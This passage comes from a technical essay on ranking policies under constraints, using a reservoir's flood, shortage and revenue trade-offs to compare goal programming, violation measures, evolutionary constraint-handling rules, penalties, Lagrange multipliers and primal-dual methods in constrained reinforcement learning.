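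| A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.525 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

No policy has a shortfall, so the first version ranks all three as equal, and a program that returns one of the tied policies might return F. The distance version does worse, ranking F first because it is closest to the targets, A second, and B last because it is so much safer than the target.

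Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, traces the fault to the idea of distance. As a policy improves, its distance from the target falls to zero, then rises once the policy passes the target. Ogryczak formally states the conflict between classical goal programming, which assumes that nothing can be better than hitting every target exactly, and Pareto dominance, which requires any improvement to count.

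With a higher revenue target, such as 120, the first version ranks A first, because A falls short by 20, B by 30 and F by 36. An operator could go further and set every objective's target beyond what any policy can reach, so that there is never a surplus to penalise. Wierzbicki objects that goal programming loses its appeal if people can set only unrealistic goals. Such targets would also no longer mark the operator's limits.

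Goal programming resembles satisficing, so one might defend it as a model of how people decide. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki reply that this defence depends on why people satisfice. If the problem is too complex to optimise, goal programming doesn't help, because it also requires solving an optimisation problem. If people could optimise but choose not to, they should know what they are giving up. An operator who is offered F should at least learn that A and B exist. F might still be a sensible choice if the list of objectives omits something, such as how easily the staff can carry out each policy.

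### Achievement functions

Wierzbicki's alternative keeps the targets but replaces the distance with an *achievement function*, which continues to rise after a policy has reached them. He describes the aim as "coming close or better". A common form is

s = minᵢ zᵢ + ε Σ zᵢ, where zᵢ = (yᵢ − bᵢ) / |bᵢ|

and ε is a small positive number. Each zᵢ is positive for a surplus and negative for a shortfall. The first term is the policy's weakest result relative to its targets, and the second gives a little credit for all the results together.

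With the same targets and ε = 0.01, the scores are:

- A: 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.1055
- B: 0.125 + 0.01 × 1.525 = 0.14025
- F: 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.052

B now comes first and F last. A dominated policy can never win, because any improvement on one objective raises the sum and can't lower the minimum. The minimum alone wouldn't guarantee this. If a variant of A earned 95 and was otherwise identical, its weakest result would still be the 0.10 on shortages, so it would tie with A. Wierzbicki advises using the minimum alone "with extreme care, if at all".

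The ranking of A and B is less secure because it depends on the revenue target. If the target rises from 80 to 85, B's revenue surplus falls to about 0.06 and becomes its weakest result. A then scores about 0.105 and B about 0.073, so A ranks above B even though the policies and the two limits haven't changed. The operator has to set the revenue target separately because neither limit covers revenue.

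Wierzbicki intends the user to explore the options by setting targets, seeing which policy ranks first, and adjusting the targets. If the operator sets the targets at B's own scores, B scores 0, and every policy that is worse on some objective scores less than 0 as long as ε is small enough. The operator can therefore bring any undominated policy on a finite list to the top, which is not always possible with a weighted sum of the objectives.

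Ogryczak also discusses a version that gives shortfalls strict priority over surpluses. It first minimises the largest shortfall, then the total shortfall, then maximises the smallest surplus and finally the total surplus. Any policy that meets all the targets therefore ranks above any that misses one, and those that meet them all are ranked by their surpluses. With a revenue target of 80, this version ranks B above A, because B's smallest surplus is 0.125 and A's is 0.10.

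### Whether margin has value

Tercan and Prabhu give an example in which leaving a margin below a limit seems to have no value. An employer will reimburse a driver's tolls on a cross-country trip up to a fixed budget. The driver gains nothing by spending less than the budget and so chooses the most enjoyable trip within it.

A flood limit might reflect a similar judgement. The authority chose 1% when it could have chosen 0.5% or 0.2%, presumably after considering what a stricter limit would cost. On this view, it has already decided that further safety isn't worth the cost, and an operator who gives up 10 units of revenue to run B is overruling that decision. Thresholds also prevent the most important objective from overriding all the others. A car programmed to give strict priority to avoiding collisions might never merge if waiting always made a collision slightly less likely.

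A limit may be only a minimum. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki distinguish a *reservation level*, which a result must reach, from an *aspiration level*, which it should reach if possible. In one of their achievement functions, a result's score rises linearly from 0 at the reservation level to 1 at the aspiration level, and policies are ranked by their lowest score. Above the aspiration level, the score increases at a rate β, which is zero for someone who sees no value in going further.

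The ranking of A and B depends on whether the operator meant 1% and 10 days as reservation levels or as aspiration levels. Suppose the reservation and aspiration levels for revenue are 80 and 100. If 1% and 10 days are reservation levels, with aspirations of 0.5% and 5 days, A scores 0.4 on floods, 0.2 on shortages and 1 on revenue. B scores at least 1 on floods and shortages and 0.5 on revenue. B ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. If 1% and 10 days are aspiration levels, both policies score at least 1 on floods and shortages, and A ranks higher because its lowest score is 1 and B's is 0.5.

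The authority's choice of 1% doesn't settle which it meant. It may have expected halving the risk to cost 40 units of revenue and decided that was too much. It could still gladly pay 10 units for B, which cuts A's flood risk by three quarters and more than halves the shortage days. Margin has no value to the authority only if it would give up no revenue for it, however little, and the limit alone doesn't show that.

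The ranking also depends on who makes it. In the toll example, margin is worthless to the driver, but the employer would save every dollar the driver didn't spend. At the reservoir, the operator may receive the revenue while the people on the shore bear the flood damage. The operator could then have no reason of its own to prefer B, even though an authority acting for everyone affected might rank B first.

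## Ranking policies that all fail

Suppose a fault in the gates makes A and B impossible to carry out. The operator still has to run the dam, but C, D and E each break at least one limit, and every mix of them does too. Adding a policy's flood probability and shortage days, each as a fraction of its limit, gives 2.4 for C and E and 3.9 for D. Any mix therefore totals at least 2.4, while a passing policy totals at most 2. People face the same kind of choice when a climate target can no longer be met, or when they have already broken a promise and must decide what to do next.

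Search methods need to compare failing policies even when a passing one exists, because learning usually starts from random settings and early policies tend to break the limits. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with emergency braking. After 50 training steps, the policy drives the vehicle into a position from which it later breaks the safety constraint, but after 10,000 steps it stays within the constraint throughout.

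A policy's feasible region is the set of starting states from which it keeps meeting the constraints. This region typically starts small and grows during training. One failing policy is better than another if its region contains the other's. For example, if one reservoir rule is safe from any starting level below the spring mark and another only from levels below the winter mark, the first ranks higher. The ranking is only partial, because two regions can overlap without either containing the other.

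### Four measures of violation

C exceeds the flood limit by 0.5 percentage points, and D exceeds the shortage limit by 20 days. E exceeds both limits, by 0.2 percentage points and 2 days. Several methods turn these excesses into one score per policy, where a lower score is better.

| Measure | C | D | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of limits broken | 1 | 1 | 2 | C and D tie, then E |
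| Sum of excesses | 0.5 | 20 | 2.2 | C, E, D |
| Sum of relative violations | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | E, C, D |
| Largest relative violation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | E, C, D |

E comes last, second or first, depending on the measure.

The sum of excesses adds percentage points to days, so the ranking can depend on the units. If the operator counted shortages in weeks, E's total would be 0.2 + 0.29 = 0.49, just below C's 0.5, and E would move ahead of C even though the effects on floods and farmers would be the same.

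Relative violations don't have this problem, because the limit changes along with the unit. But they depend on how the authority words the limit. It could require at least a 99% chance of a year without floods, instead of a flood probability of at most 1%. C's chance is 98.5%, so its relative violation would be 0.5/99, or about 0.005. E's would be about 0.002 on floods and still 0.2 on shortages. C would then rank ahead of E on both relative measures, although the same policies pass and fail under either wording. Relative violation is also undefined when the limit is zero, as in a ban on any deaths.

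The two relative measures can rank policies differently. A policy G with a flood probability of 1.3% and 13 shortage days has relative violations of 0.3 and 0.3. Its sum of 0.6 is worse than C's 0.5, but its largest violation, 0.3, is better than C's.

Each of the two sums contains an exchange rate between floods and shortages. Let w be the number of excess shortage days that are as bad as one excess percentage point of flood probability. C then scores 0.5w, D scores 20 and E scores 0.2w + 2. The order depends on w:

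- below about 6.7: C, E, D;
- between 6.7 and 40: E, C, D;
- between 40 and 90: E, D, C;
- above 90: D, E, C.

Adding the raw excesses together sets w at 1 if time is measured in days and at 7 if it is measured in weeks. Dividing each excess by its limit before adding sets w at 10, because the limits are 1% and 10 days. The limits alone don't determine which value is right.

### MaxSat and ConSat

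Skalse and Abate define two orderings that use thresholds to rank every policy, including those that fail. *MaxSat* ranks policies by how many thresholds they reach. With the operator's two limits as thresholds, A and B reach both, C and D reach one, and E reaches none.

MaxSat needs no common unit, but it doesn't account for the size of a violation, so a flood probability of 1.01% counts the same as one of 50%. The result also depends on how the authority divides its requirements. If it replaced the annual shortage limit with a separate limit for each month of the irrigation season, D might break five limits instead of one.

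*ConSat* has a single limit. Let V₁ be the limited score, c its threshold and V₂ the main score. Then π′ ranks above π if either

- V₁(π) < c and V₁(π) < V₁(π′), or
- V₁(π) and V₁(π′) are both at least c, and V₂(π) < V₂(π′).

Passing policies therefore rank above failing ones. The main score orders the passing policies, and the limited score alone orders the failing ones. If no policy can reach the threshold, ConSat amounts to maximising V₁.

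ConSat ranks the five reservoir policies D, A, B, E, C under the flood limit alone and C, A, B, E, D under the shortage limit alone. It takes only one limit, so it never has to weigh violations of different limits against each other. It also ignores the main objective once a policy fails, so a policy that earned nothing and had a flood probability of 1.49% would rank above C, which earns 130 and has a probability of 1.5%.

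Applying ConSat to two limits requires a way to combine them. One way is strict priority, which needs no exchange rate between them. If the flood limit takes priority, the three failing policies rank D, E, C. If the shortage limit takes priority, the ranking reverses to C, E, D.

### Rules from evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, select the better ones and vary them to produce the next generation. The first generation may contain no candidate that meets the constraints, so the designers of these algorithms have had to write explicit rules for comparing failures. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, uses three:

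1. A passing candidate beats a failing one.
2. Of two passing candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
3. Of two failing candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

Deb rescales the constraints before adding up their violations, "to avoid any bias from any particular constraint". For limits like the operator's, this means using relative violations, with w at 10.

The third rule ignores the objective because, Deb argues, a designer wouldn't work out the cost of a design that nobody can use. This is reasonable for a beam that would break under its load, but less convincing for an operator who has to run C, D or E next year and will receive the 130, 140 or 85 units of revenue.

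One of Deb's experiments tests the third rule almost in isolation. An earlier method by Powell and Skolnick also ranks every passing candidate above every failing one, but it ranks the failing ones by the objective plus a weighted violation. Deb ran both methods 50 times on a two-variable problem where about 0.7% of the search space met the constraints. With a weight of 1, the earlier method found no passing solution in 11 runs. Deb's rules found one every time and came within 1% of the true optimum in 58% of runs. In one of the failed runs, the search had settled near the point that would have been best without constraints. A larger weight on violations makes this less likely.

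Deb's results depended on more than the rules. On a welded-beam design problem, 28 of 50 runs came within 1% of the best known cost when the algorithm represented each design by real numbers and kept its candidates spread out. With the same rules but binary strings instead of real numbers, no run came within 50% of that cost.

Ignoring the objectives of failing candidates can also hurt a search. If the passing solutions lie in separate regions, the search may have to go through failing ones to get from one region to another. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, therefore sometimes use the objectives of failing candidates. Their method sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours. If both pass, it compares their objectives. If at least one fails, it compares their objectives with probability P and their violations otherwise.

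With P = 0.45 and relative violations, C would beat E on revenue in 45% of direct comparisons and lose to it in the other 55%. Sorting the same policies twice can therefore produce different orders, so stochastic ranking doesn't define a fixed order of policies.

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 problems with 30 runs each. Setting P to 0, which always ranks failing candidates by violation, gave worse results than setting it to 0.45 on six problems and roughly the same results on the others. Raising P to 0.475 improved results on most problems, but on one of them only 6 of the 30 runs found a passing solution.

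In *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, Takahama and Sakai (2008) use a tolerance ε instead of chance. If two candidates' violations are both at most ε, or are equal, the candidates are ranked by their objectives. Otherwise the one with the smaller violation ranks higher. With ε = 0 this matches Deb's rules except in how it treats failing candidates with equal violations, and with ε infinite it ignores the constraints. Using the sum of relative violations and ε = 0.5, C ranks above E because both are within the tolerance and C earns more. D exceeds the tolerance and ranks last. But C would also rank above A and B, which pass. Takahama and Sakai start with a positive tolerance and reduce it to zero during the search.

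They define violation as either the largest excess or a sum of excesses. On four problems with equality constraints, their method matched or beat Runarsson and Yao's published results with fewer evaluations. But it also used a different search algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ranking rule contributed.

The winning entry in a 2025 competition on constrained optimisation also used a shrinking tolerance. In *RDEx-CSOP*, Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare it with three other entries on 28 problems, with 25 runs each. The winner had the highest total score, mainly because it reached good solutions sooner. The four entries didn't differ significantly in the quality of their final solutions (p = 0.41). The winning program averages the excesses without dividing them by the limits, so rescaling one constraint could change how it ranks failing candidates.

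Most later algorithms use these rules as components, according to *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025). *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025) includes seven rules as options, including versions of feasibility first, a fixed tolerance and stochastic ranking. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies stochastic ranking to learned policies, but compares only those that have faced the same training problem.

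Another option is to treat total violation as an additional objective. *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2006. If the operator compared C, D and E by Pareto dominance on revenue and total relative violation, none would dominate another, because the policies with more revenue also have larger violations.

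All these experiments judge a ranking rule by the solutions the search eventually finds. In a search, a failing candidate can deserve a high rank because varying it is likely to produce a good policy that passes, even if the candidate itself would be terrible to run. But an operator with no passing policy has to run the top-ranked one, and a rule's success in search is little evidence that it ranks the right policy first.

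### The smallest change of limits

Another approach is to find the smallest change to the limits that would let a policy pass. With A and B unavailable, the authority has at least two candidates for that change.

It could raise the flood limit from 1% to 1.4% and leave the shortage limit alone. A mix that runs C with probability 2/3 and E with probability 1/3 would then pass, with a flood probability of 1.4%, 10 shortage days and a revenue of 115. Or it could raise the limits to 1.2% and 12 days, which would let E pass with a revenue of 85.

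Adding the changes in percentage points and days gives 0.4 for the first option and 2.2 for the second. Adding the relative changes gives 0.4 for both. The straight-line distance between the old and new limits, calculated from the relative changes, is 0.4 for the first and √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 for the second. The authority could therefore prefer either option, or neither, depending on how it measures distance.

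Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds a smallest change for any finite CMDP with a known model. They work with occupancy measures, which list how often a policy takes each action in each state. If no policy meets the constraints, the set of achievable occupancy measures and the set that meets the constraints don't touch. The algorithm finds the shortest vector

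v = d − z,

where d is achievable and z meets the constraints. Shifting the constraint set by v is the smallest shift that makes the problem feasible. When the constraints are linear, as limits on expected totals are, the algorithm's policies also approach the lowest cost possible under the shifted constraints.

Grontas and colleagues try this on a grid of 625 squares with 45 obstacles, where a traveller must reach the far corner within limits on collisions and path length. In one infeasible case, the resulting policy has the traveller avoid the obstacles and head for the destination only if it happens to end up nearby. With a stricter limit on path length, the policy appears to choose at random between reaching the destination by a route that isn't safe enough and wandering around a safe part of the grid. A designer might well prefer to commit to one of these.

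The length of v depends on the model. For a single limit of the form Σ E(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ b, where E is the charge for each state and action, the distance from a policy's occupancy measure to the nearest one that meets the limit is

(excess over b) / √(Σ E(s, a)²).

Suppose a flood charge of 1 applies to 4 combinations of state and action, and a shortage charge of 1 applies to 100. The divisors are 2 and 10, so a given excess counts five times as much for floods as for shortages. Switching from days to weeks makes no difference, because it changes the excess and the divisor by the same factor. But if the modeller divided the flood states more finely, giving 16 combinations, the divisor would rise to 4 and the same flood risk would count half as much. Few authorities would want the weight given to floods to depend on how finely the model divides its states.

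### Does incomparability rule out a ranking?

Floods and shortages have no common unit, which might suggest that failing policies cannot be ranked satisfactorily. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking, offers some support for this view. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule can meet three apparently mild conditions only by making one individual a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The conditions are that the rule accepts any combination of individual rankings, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options using only how the individuals rank that pair. *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, a 1986 book by Arrow and Hervé Raynaud, considers the analogous problem in which criteria replace individuals.

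At the reservoir, the failing policies rank D, E, C on the flood limit and C, E, D on the shortage limit. If the operator had only these two orders, any rule that met Arrow's conditions would let one limit prevail. But the operator also knows that D's excess of 20 days is ten times E's excess of 2, and this ratio is the same in weeks or hours. A scale on which ratios have meaning but the unit is arbitrary is called a *ratio scale*.

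Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, work out which rules remain when each individual's utility is on such a scale and the units can't be compared. They require the ranking to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the scores can't reverse a strict preference. They also require it to respect Pareto dominance, a condition known as Strong Pareto. If all scores are positive, the only rules left are weighted products,

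u₁^a₁ × u₂^a₂ × … × uₙ^aₙ,

with positive exponents. If scores can be zero, no rule is left.

For quantities that the operator wants to keep low, the analogous rule prefers the lowest product. Multiplying flood probability by shortage days gives 13.5 for C, 14.4 for E and 27 for D. Counting in weeks divides every product by 7 and leaves the order unchanged. Someone still has to choose the exponents, however, and squaring the flood probability puts E ahead of C, with 17.3 against 20.3. The product also doesn't depend on the limits. Without squaring, a policy with a 4% flood probability and one shortage day would score 4, which is better than A's 7.2.

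Multiplying violations instead of scores takes the limits into account, but the product is zero for any policy that meets at least one limit. C's product is 0.5 × 0 = 0 and D's is 0 × 20 = 0, while E's is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. C and D therefore tie with each other and with A, which breaks no limit.

No other continuous rule can do better for violations. C breaks only the flood limit and D only the shortage limit. Changing a violation's unit has the same effect on the numbers as changing its size, so if the ranking can't depend on the units, the sizes of the two violations can't affect how C and D compare. Suppose C ranks above D. It must also rank above a policy that exceeds the shortage limit by a millionth of a day, and by continuity it must rank at least level with a policy that has no violation. This contradicts Strong Pareto. Ranking D above C leads to the same contradiction. If C and D tie,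 D must also tie with a policy that exceeds the flood limit by twice as much as C. C then ties with that policy too, which again contradicts Strong Pareto.

Someone who gives up continuity can use strict priority, which is consistent with dominance and doesn't depend on units. However, an arbitrarily small excess over the first limit then outweighs any excess over the second.

The argument also depends on the rule using only the violations. A rule that also uses the limits can divide each violation by its limit and add up the results. This sum is continuous, respects dominance among violations and gives the same answer in days and weeks. So the impossibility result shows only that the operator needs some comparison between floods and shortages to rank failing policies. The limits provide one only if the authority accepts that reaching twice one limit is as bad as reaching twice the other.

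The authority could make the comparison directly by asking the people affected how many extra shortage days they would accept to avoid one percentage point of flood risk. The answer wouldn't need to be precise, because E has the smallest weighted sum of excesses for any figure between about 7 and 90 days.

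## Comparing a policy that passes with one that fails

Once the gates are repaired, the operator can choose from all five policies again. C earns 30 units more than A but exceeds the flood limit by half a percentage point. A large enough gain in revenue can make up for that excess under a penalty rule, but no gain can under strict priority.

### The jump at the limit

Deb's first rule and the convention of Roijers and colleagues both rank any policy that passes above any policy that fails, so A and B rank above C, D and E regardless of reward.

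Suppose A's flood probability rose from 0.8% to 1%. A would still pass, and its rank under the CMDP rule would not change. If the probability then rose by another 0.001 percentage points, or one extra flood in 100,000 years, A would rank below every passing policy, even one that earned a single unit. The second increase is 1/200 the size of the first.

No gain in revenue, however large, outweighs an excess, however small. (This jump also violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory.)

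### A price on violation

A penalty replaces the jump with a slope. One version gives each policy the score

revenue − λ × (sum of relative violations),

where λ is the price of exceeding a limit by its own full amount. For the reservoir, that means one percentage point of flood probability or 10 shortage days. A scores 100 and B scores 90 at any price. C scores 130 − 0.5λ, D scores 140 − 2λ and E scores 85 − 0.4λ.

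| Price λ | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| below 6.7 | D, C, A, B, E |
| 6.7 to 20 | C, D, A, B, E |
| 20 to 25 | C, A, D, B, E |
| 25 to 34.4 | C, A, B, D, E |
| 34.4 to 60 | C, A, B, E, D |
| 60 to 80 | A, C, B, E, D |
| 80 to 450 | A, B, C, E, D |
| above 450 | A, B, E, C, D |

C ranks above A when λ is below 60 and above B when λ is below 80. When λ is above 80, the two passing policies take the top two places, as they do under strict priority. But E, which has the smallest total violation of the failing policies, ranks above C only when λ exceeds 450. At that level, the penalty for one percentage point of flood probability is more than four times A's revenue.

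So a single number determines how passing policies compare with failing ones and how failing ones compare with each other. An authority might want a separate rule for each case, using a price of 70 when one policy passes and the other fails, and the smaller total violation when both fail. C would then beat B by 95 to 90, B would beat E, which it dominates, and E would beat C, because E's total violation is 0.4 and C's is 0.5. These results form a cycle, so the two rules together don't give a ranking.

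### Exact penalties

Suppose the only options are A, C and mixes of the two. A mix that runs C with probability p earns 100 + 30p and has a flood probability of 0.8 + 0.7p percent. The best passing mix has p = 2/7, which brings the flood probability to exactly 1% and earns about 108.6.

If the authority raised the limit to 1.1%, p could rise to 3/7 and revenue to about 112.9. Each percentage point added to the limit is therefore worth about 42.9 units of revenue. This rate is the limit's *Lagrange multiplier*, which economists also call a shadow price.

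Multipliers determine how large a penalty weight has to be. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) and *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) state the theorem on *exact penalties*. If the penalty weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier, the penalised problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one. The reservoir example shows that the weight should be strictly larger. At exactly 42.9, any increase in p beyond 2/7 raises revenue and the penalty by the same amount, so the best passing mix ties with every failing mix up to and including C. At any higher weight, the best passing mix is the only optimum.

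The theorem covers only which policy ranks first. With a penalty weight of 50, the best mix scores 108.6, C scores 105 and A scores 100. The best mix correctly ranks first, but C ranks above A even though C fails and A passes.

A price above 60 ranks that pair correctly, but other mixes need a higher one. With p = 0.29, the flood probability is 1.003% and revenue is 108.7, so the price must exceed 2,900 to rank this mix below A. The required price grows without bound as the mix's flood probability gets closer to the limit, so no finite price reproduces strict priority once mixes are available, although one always exists for a finite list of policies.

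Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that, in practice, large penalty coefficients can also amplify the errors in a learning program's estimates.

### Lagrange multipliers

The penalties above charge only for the excess over a limit. The *Lagrangian* also gives credit for margin:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multipliers λᵢ, which can't be negative, to make L as low as possible. If the policy passes, the opponent can do no better than setting every multiplier to zero, which makes L equal to V₀. If it fails, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising the multiplier on a broken limit without bound. Solving the CMDP therefore means finding the policy with the highest L against this opponent.

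Finding the best multipliers, fixing them, and then maximising L as an ordinary single-reward problem is a mistake that Csaba Szepesvári calls "the scalarization fallacy" in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The mixes of A and C show what goes wrong. The last column subtracts 42.9 for each percentage point of flood probability and omits the constant λc, which is the same for every policy.

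| Probability of running C | Revenue | Flood probability | Result | Revenue minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 100 | 0.8% | passes | 65.7 |
| 2/7 | 108.6 | 1% | passes | 65.7 |
| 1/2 | 115 | 1.15% | fails | 65.7 |
| 1 (C alone) | 130 | 1.5% | fails | 65.7 |

At one weight on the constraint, every mix gets the same score. At a lower weight C alone scores highest, and at a higher weight A alone does, so no weight singles out the mix that solves the problem.

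Szepesvári argues that maximising L isn't enough, because a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while some CMDPs need a randomised policy. In his two-state example, the best policy moves right with probability 1/3. The correct multiplier is 1, which gives every policy a combined total of 0.5 on the two objectives.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. But playing rock every time isn't safe for her, because Bob could switch to paper. Similarly, the right mix is the one that still does well if the multipliers change in response to it.

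Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a patroller must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outposts and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, and the patroller then spends a third of its time at each place.

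Suppose the patroller receives a reward of 1 at the base and a reward equal to the outpost's multiplier at each outpost. If both multipliers are below 1, the patroller does best by spending half its time at the base. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, staying at that outpost forever is best. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, including policies that never visit one of the outposts.

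If the operator can't use mixes, the Lagrangian may never rank the best passing policy first. For example, a policy H with a revenue of 105, a flood probability of 1% and 9 shortage days would be the best passing policy, since A earns only 100. But C scores higher than H at any price below 50, and A scores higher than H at any price above 25. A penalty only on the excess over a limit would rank H first if its price were above 50.

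Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. For any fixed weight on sin x, the weighted sum is smallest at one end of the range, while the constrained solution lies inside it. They criticise weighted sums, but not penalties on the amount by which a limit is exceeded.

A multiplier is also a poor guide to how much flood risk matters away from the limit. If every percentage point were worth 42.9 units to the authority, it would be indifferent between all mixes of A and C and would have no reason to stop at 1%. A limit of 1% makes more sense if each further point does more harm than the last. But then 42.9 is too low a weight for judging C, which exceeds the limit by half a point.

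### How primal-dual methods find the mix

*Primal-dual* methods adjust the policy and the multiplier in turn. Each round improves the policy at the current price and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (flood probability − limit)).

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

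Suppose the method chooses between A and C, with η = 10 and a multiplier that starts at 0. C is the better choice whenever the multiplier is below 42.9, and each round with C raises it by 5. After nine rounds the multiplier reaches 45, so A becomes the better choice, and each round with A lowers it by 2. The multiplier is 46 after the twelfth round, and from then on the method repeats a cycle of seven rounds: A, A, C, A, A, A, C.

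The price keeps moving between 41 and 47, and no round produces a mix. But C is chosen in two of every seven rounds, which is exactly the right share. Over a full cycle, the average flood probability is 1% and the average revenue is 108.6. The shares must work out this way because the price can stay within a fixed range only if its rises and falls cancel.

The solution is therefore the average of the policies, and the last policy may be far from it. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats the procedure as a game between one player who picks policies and another who sets the costs. If both players use suitable learning rules, then after K rounds the average policy's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

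Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this average is awkward to use because the user has to store every intermediate policy and draw one at random. In the reservoir example, the user would draw C two times in seven.

Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, so that each price has a single best policy. With a bonus weight of 1 on the choice between A and C, the 2/7 mix is the unique best policy at a price of about 44.2. Even with the bonus, the score can rank a policy that fails the limit above one that passes. A mix with p = 0.3 fails, with a flood probability of 1.01%, but still scores higher than A. They prove that their method's final policy converges, and that the number of updates needed to come within ε of the solution grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵.

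Szepesvári suggests changing the relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the variable that was updated more slowly settled. Most of the two-speed methods he surveyed update the multiplier more slowly, which leaves the policy swinging between extremes. He recommends updating the policy more slowly instead, although he had not seen a complete analysis of that approach.

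Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and keep updating the multiplier while the system runs. The multiplier then records how far behind the patroller is at each outpost, and the patroller changes policy when the shortfall grows large enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1 and that the reward is within a margin of the best possible, where the margin shrinks with the step size. At the reservoir, this would mean running C in two years out of seven on a schedule set by past flood risk.

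### Learning near the limit

The example with A and C assumes that the policy responds at once to a new multiplier, but a learning program takes time to respond. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the patrol problem, the policy did not switch until about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier passed the critical value. During that delay, the multiplier kept growing and the shortfall got worse.

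*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports a typical case with a simulated ant. The average cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, then rose as the program gave up its margin below the limit to earn more reward. The cost exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions and then fell back below it, so stopping the training at 800,000 would have produced a failing policy.

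CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adds a correction only while the policy's cost exceeds its limit. The correction grows with the excess, but it is smaller where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, because a large correction there could overshoot. On a simulated humanoid, recovery took 2.3 training epochs on average where cost was least sensitive to the policy and 6.2 where it was most sensitive.

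The researchers compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. On five of the tasks, CSPO's final cost was between 23.4 and 24.5. A method that doesn't reward a policy for being further below the limit should end up this close to it.

The policies were trained with a penalty on cost, but the results were judged by strict priority, with the highest return among the methods that met the cost limit marked as best. On the CarGoal task, where the limit was 25, PPO-Lag had a return of 27.70 and a cost of 26.8, while CSPO had a return of 27.11 and a cost of 24.0, so CSPO won. If the ranking had instead subtracted a penalty for excess cost, PPO-Lag would have won with any penalty below about 0.33 units of return per unit of excess cost. The 95% interval for PPO-Lag's cost runs from 24.8 to 28.8, so PPO-Lag may have met the limit.

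Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace some of the trouble to a jump in the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier is zero if the policy is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is above. They replace this with a multiplier that rises smoothly and can start rising before the policy reaches the limit.

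The method's penalty becomes positive when two averages of the limited quantity add up to more than the limit. One is the plain average over trial runs, and the other gives more weight to runs with high returns. If the two are equal, the penalty begins at half the limit, so an operator with a 1% flood limit would penalize A, at 0.8%, but not B, at 0.2%. On HASARD, a set of tasks that the program sees in first person, the method got higher returns than the human baseline while staying within the limit in 6 of 18 settings.

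### A sharp line or a price

A hard limit is easier to enforce than a trade-off between flood probability and revenue. To tell whether the operator may run C, an inspector needs only C's flood probability and the limit. With a trade-off, the inspector would also have to check the revenue forecast and defend the value of λ.

A fixed limit also makes violations harder to excuse. The operator who benefits from C's revenue may also be the one estimating its flood risk, and each small excess can look worth the money when considered separately. Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that, in training, raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. In their example, the designers of a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap could accept a small gap in return for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

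They also found limits easier to work with. In one experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for a class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. A primal-dual method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values used as step sizes. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient, but each attempt would have required another training run.

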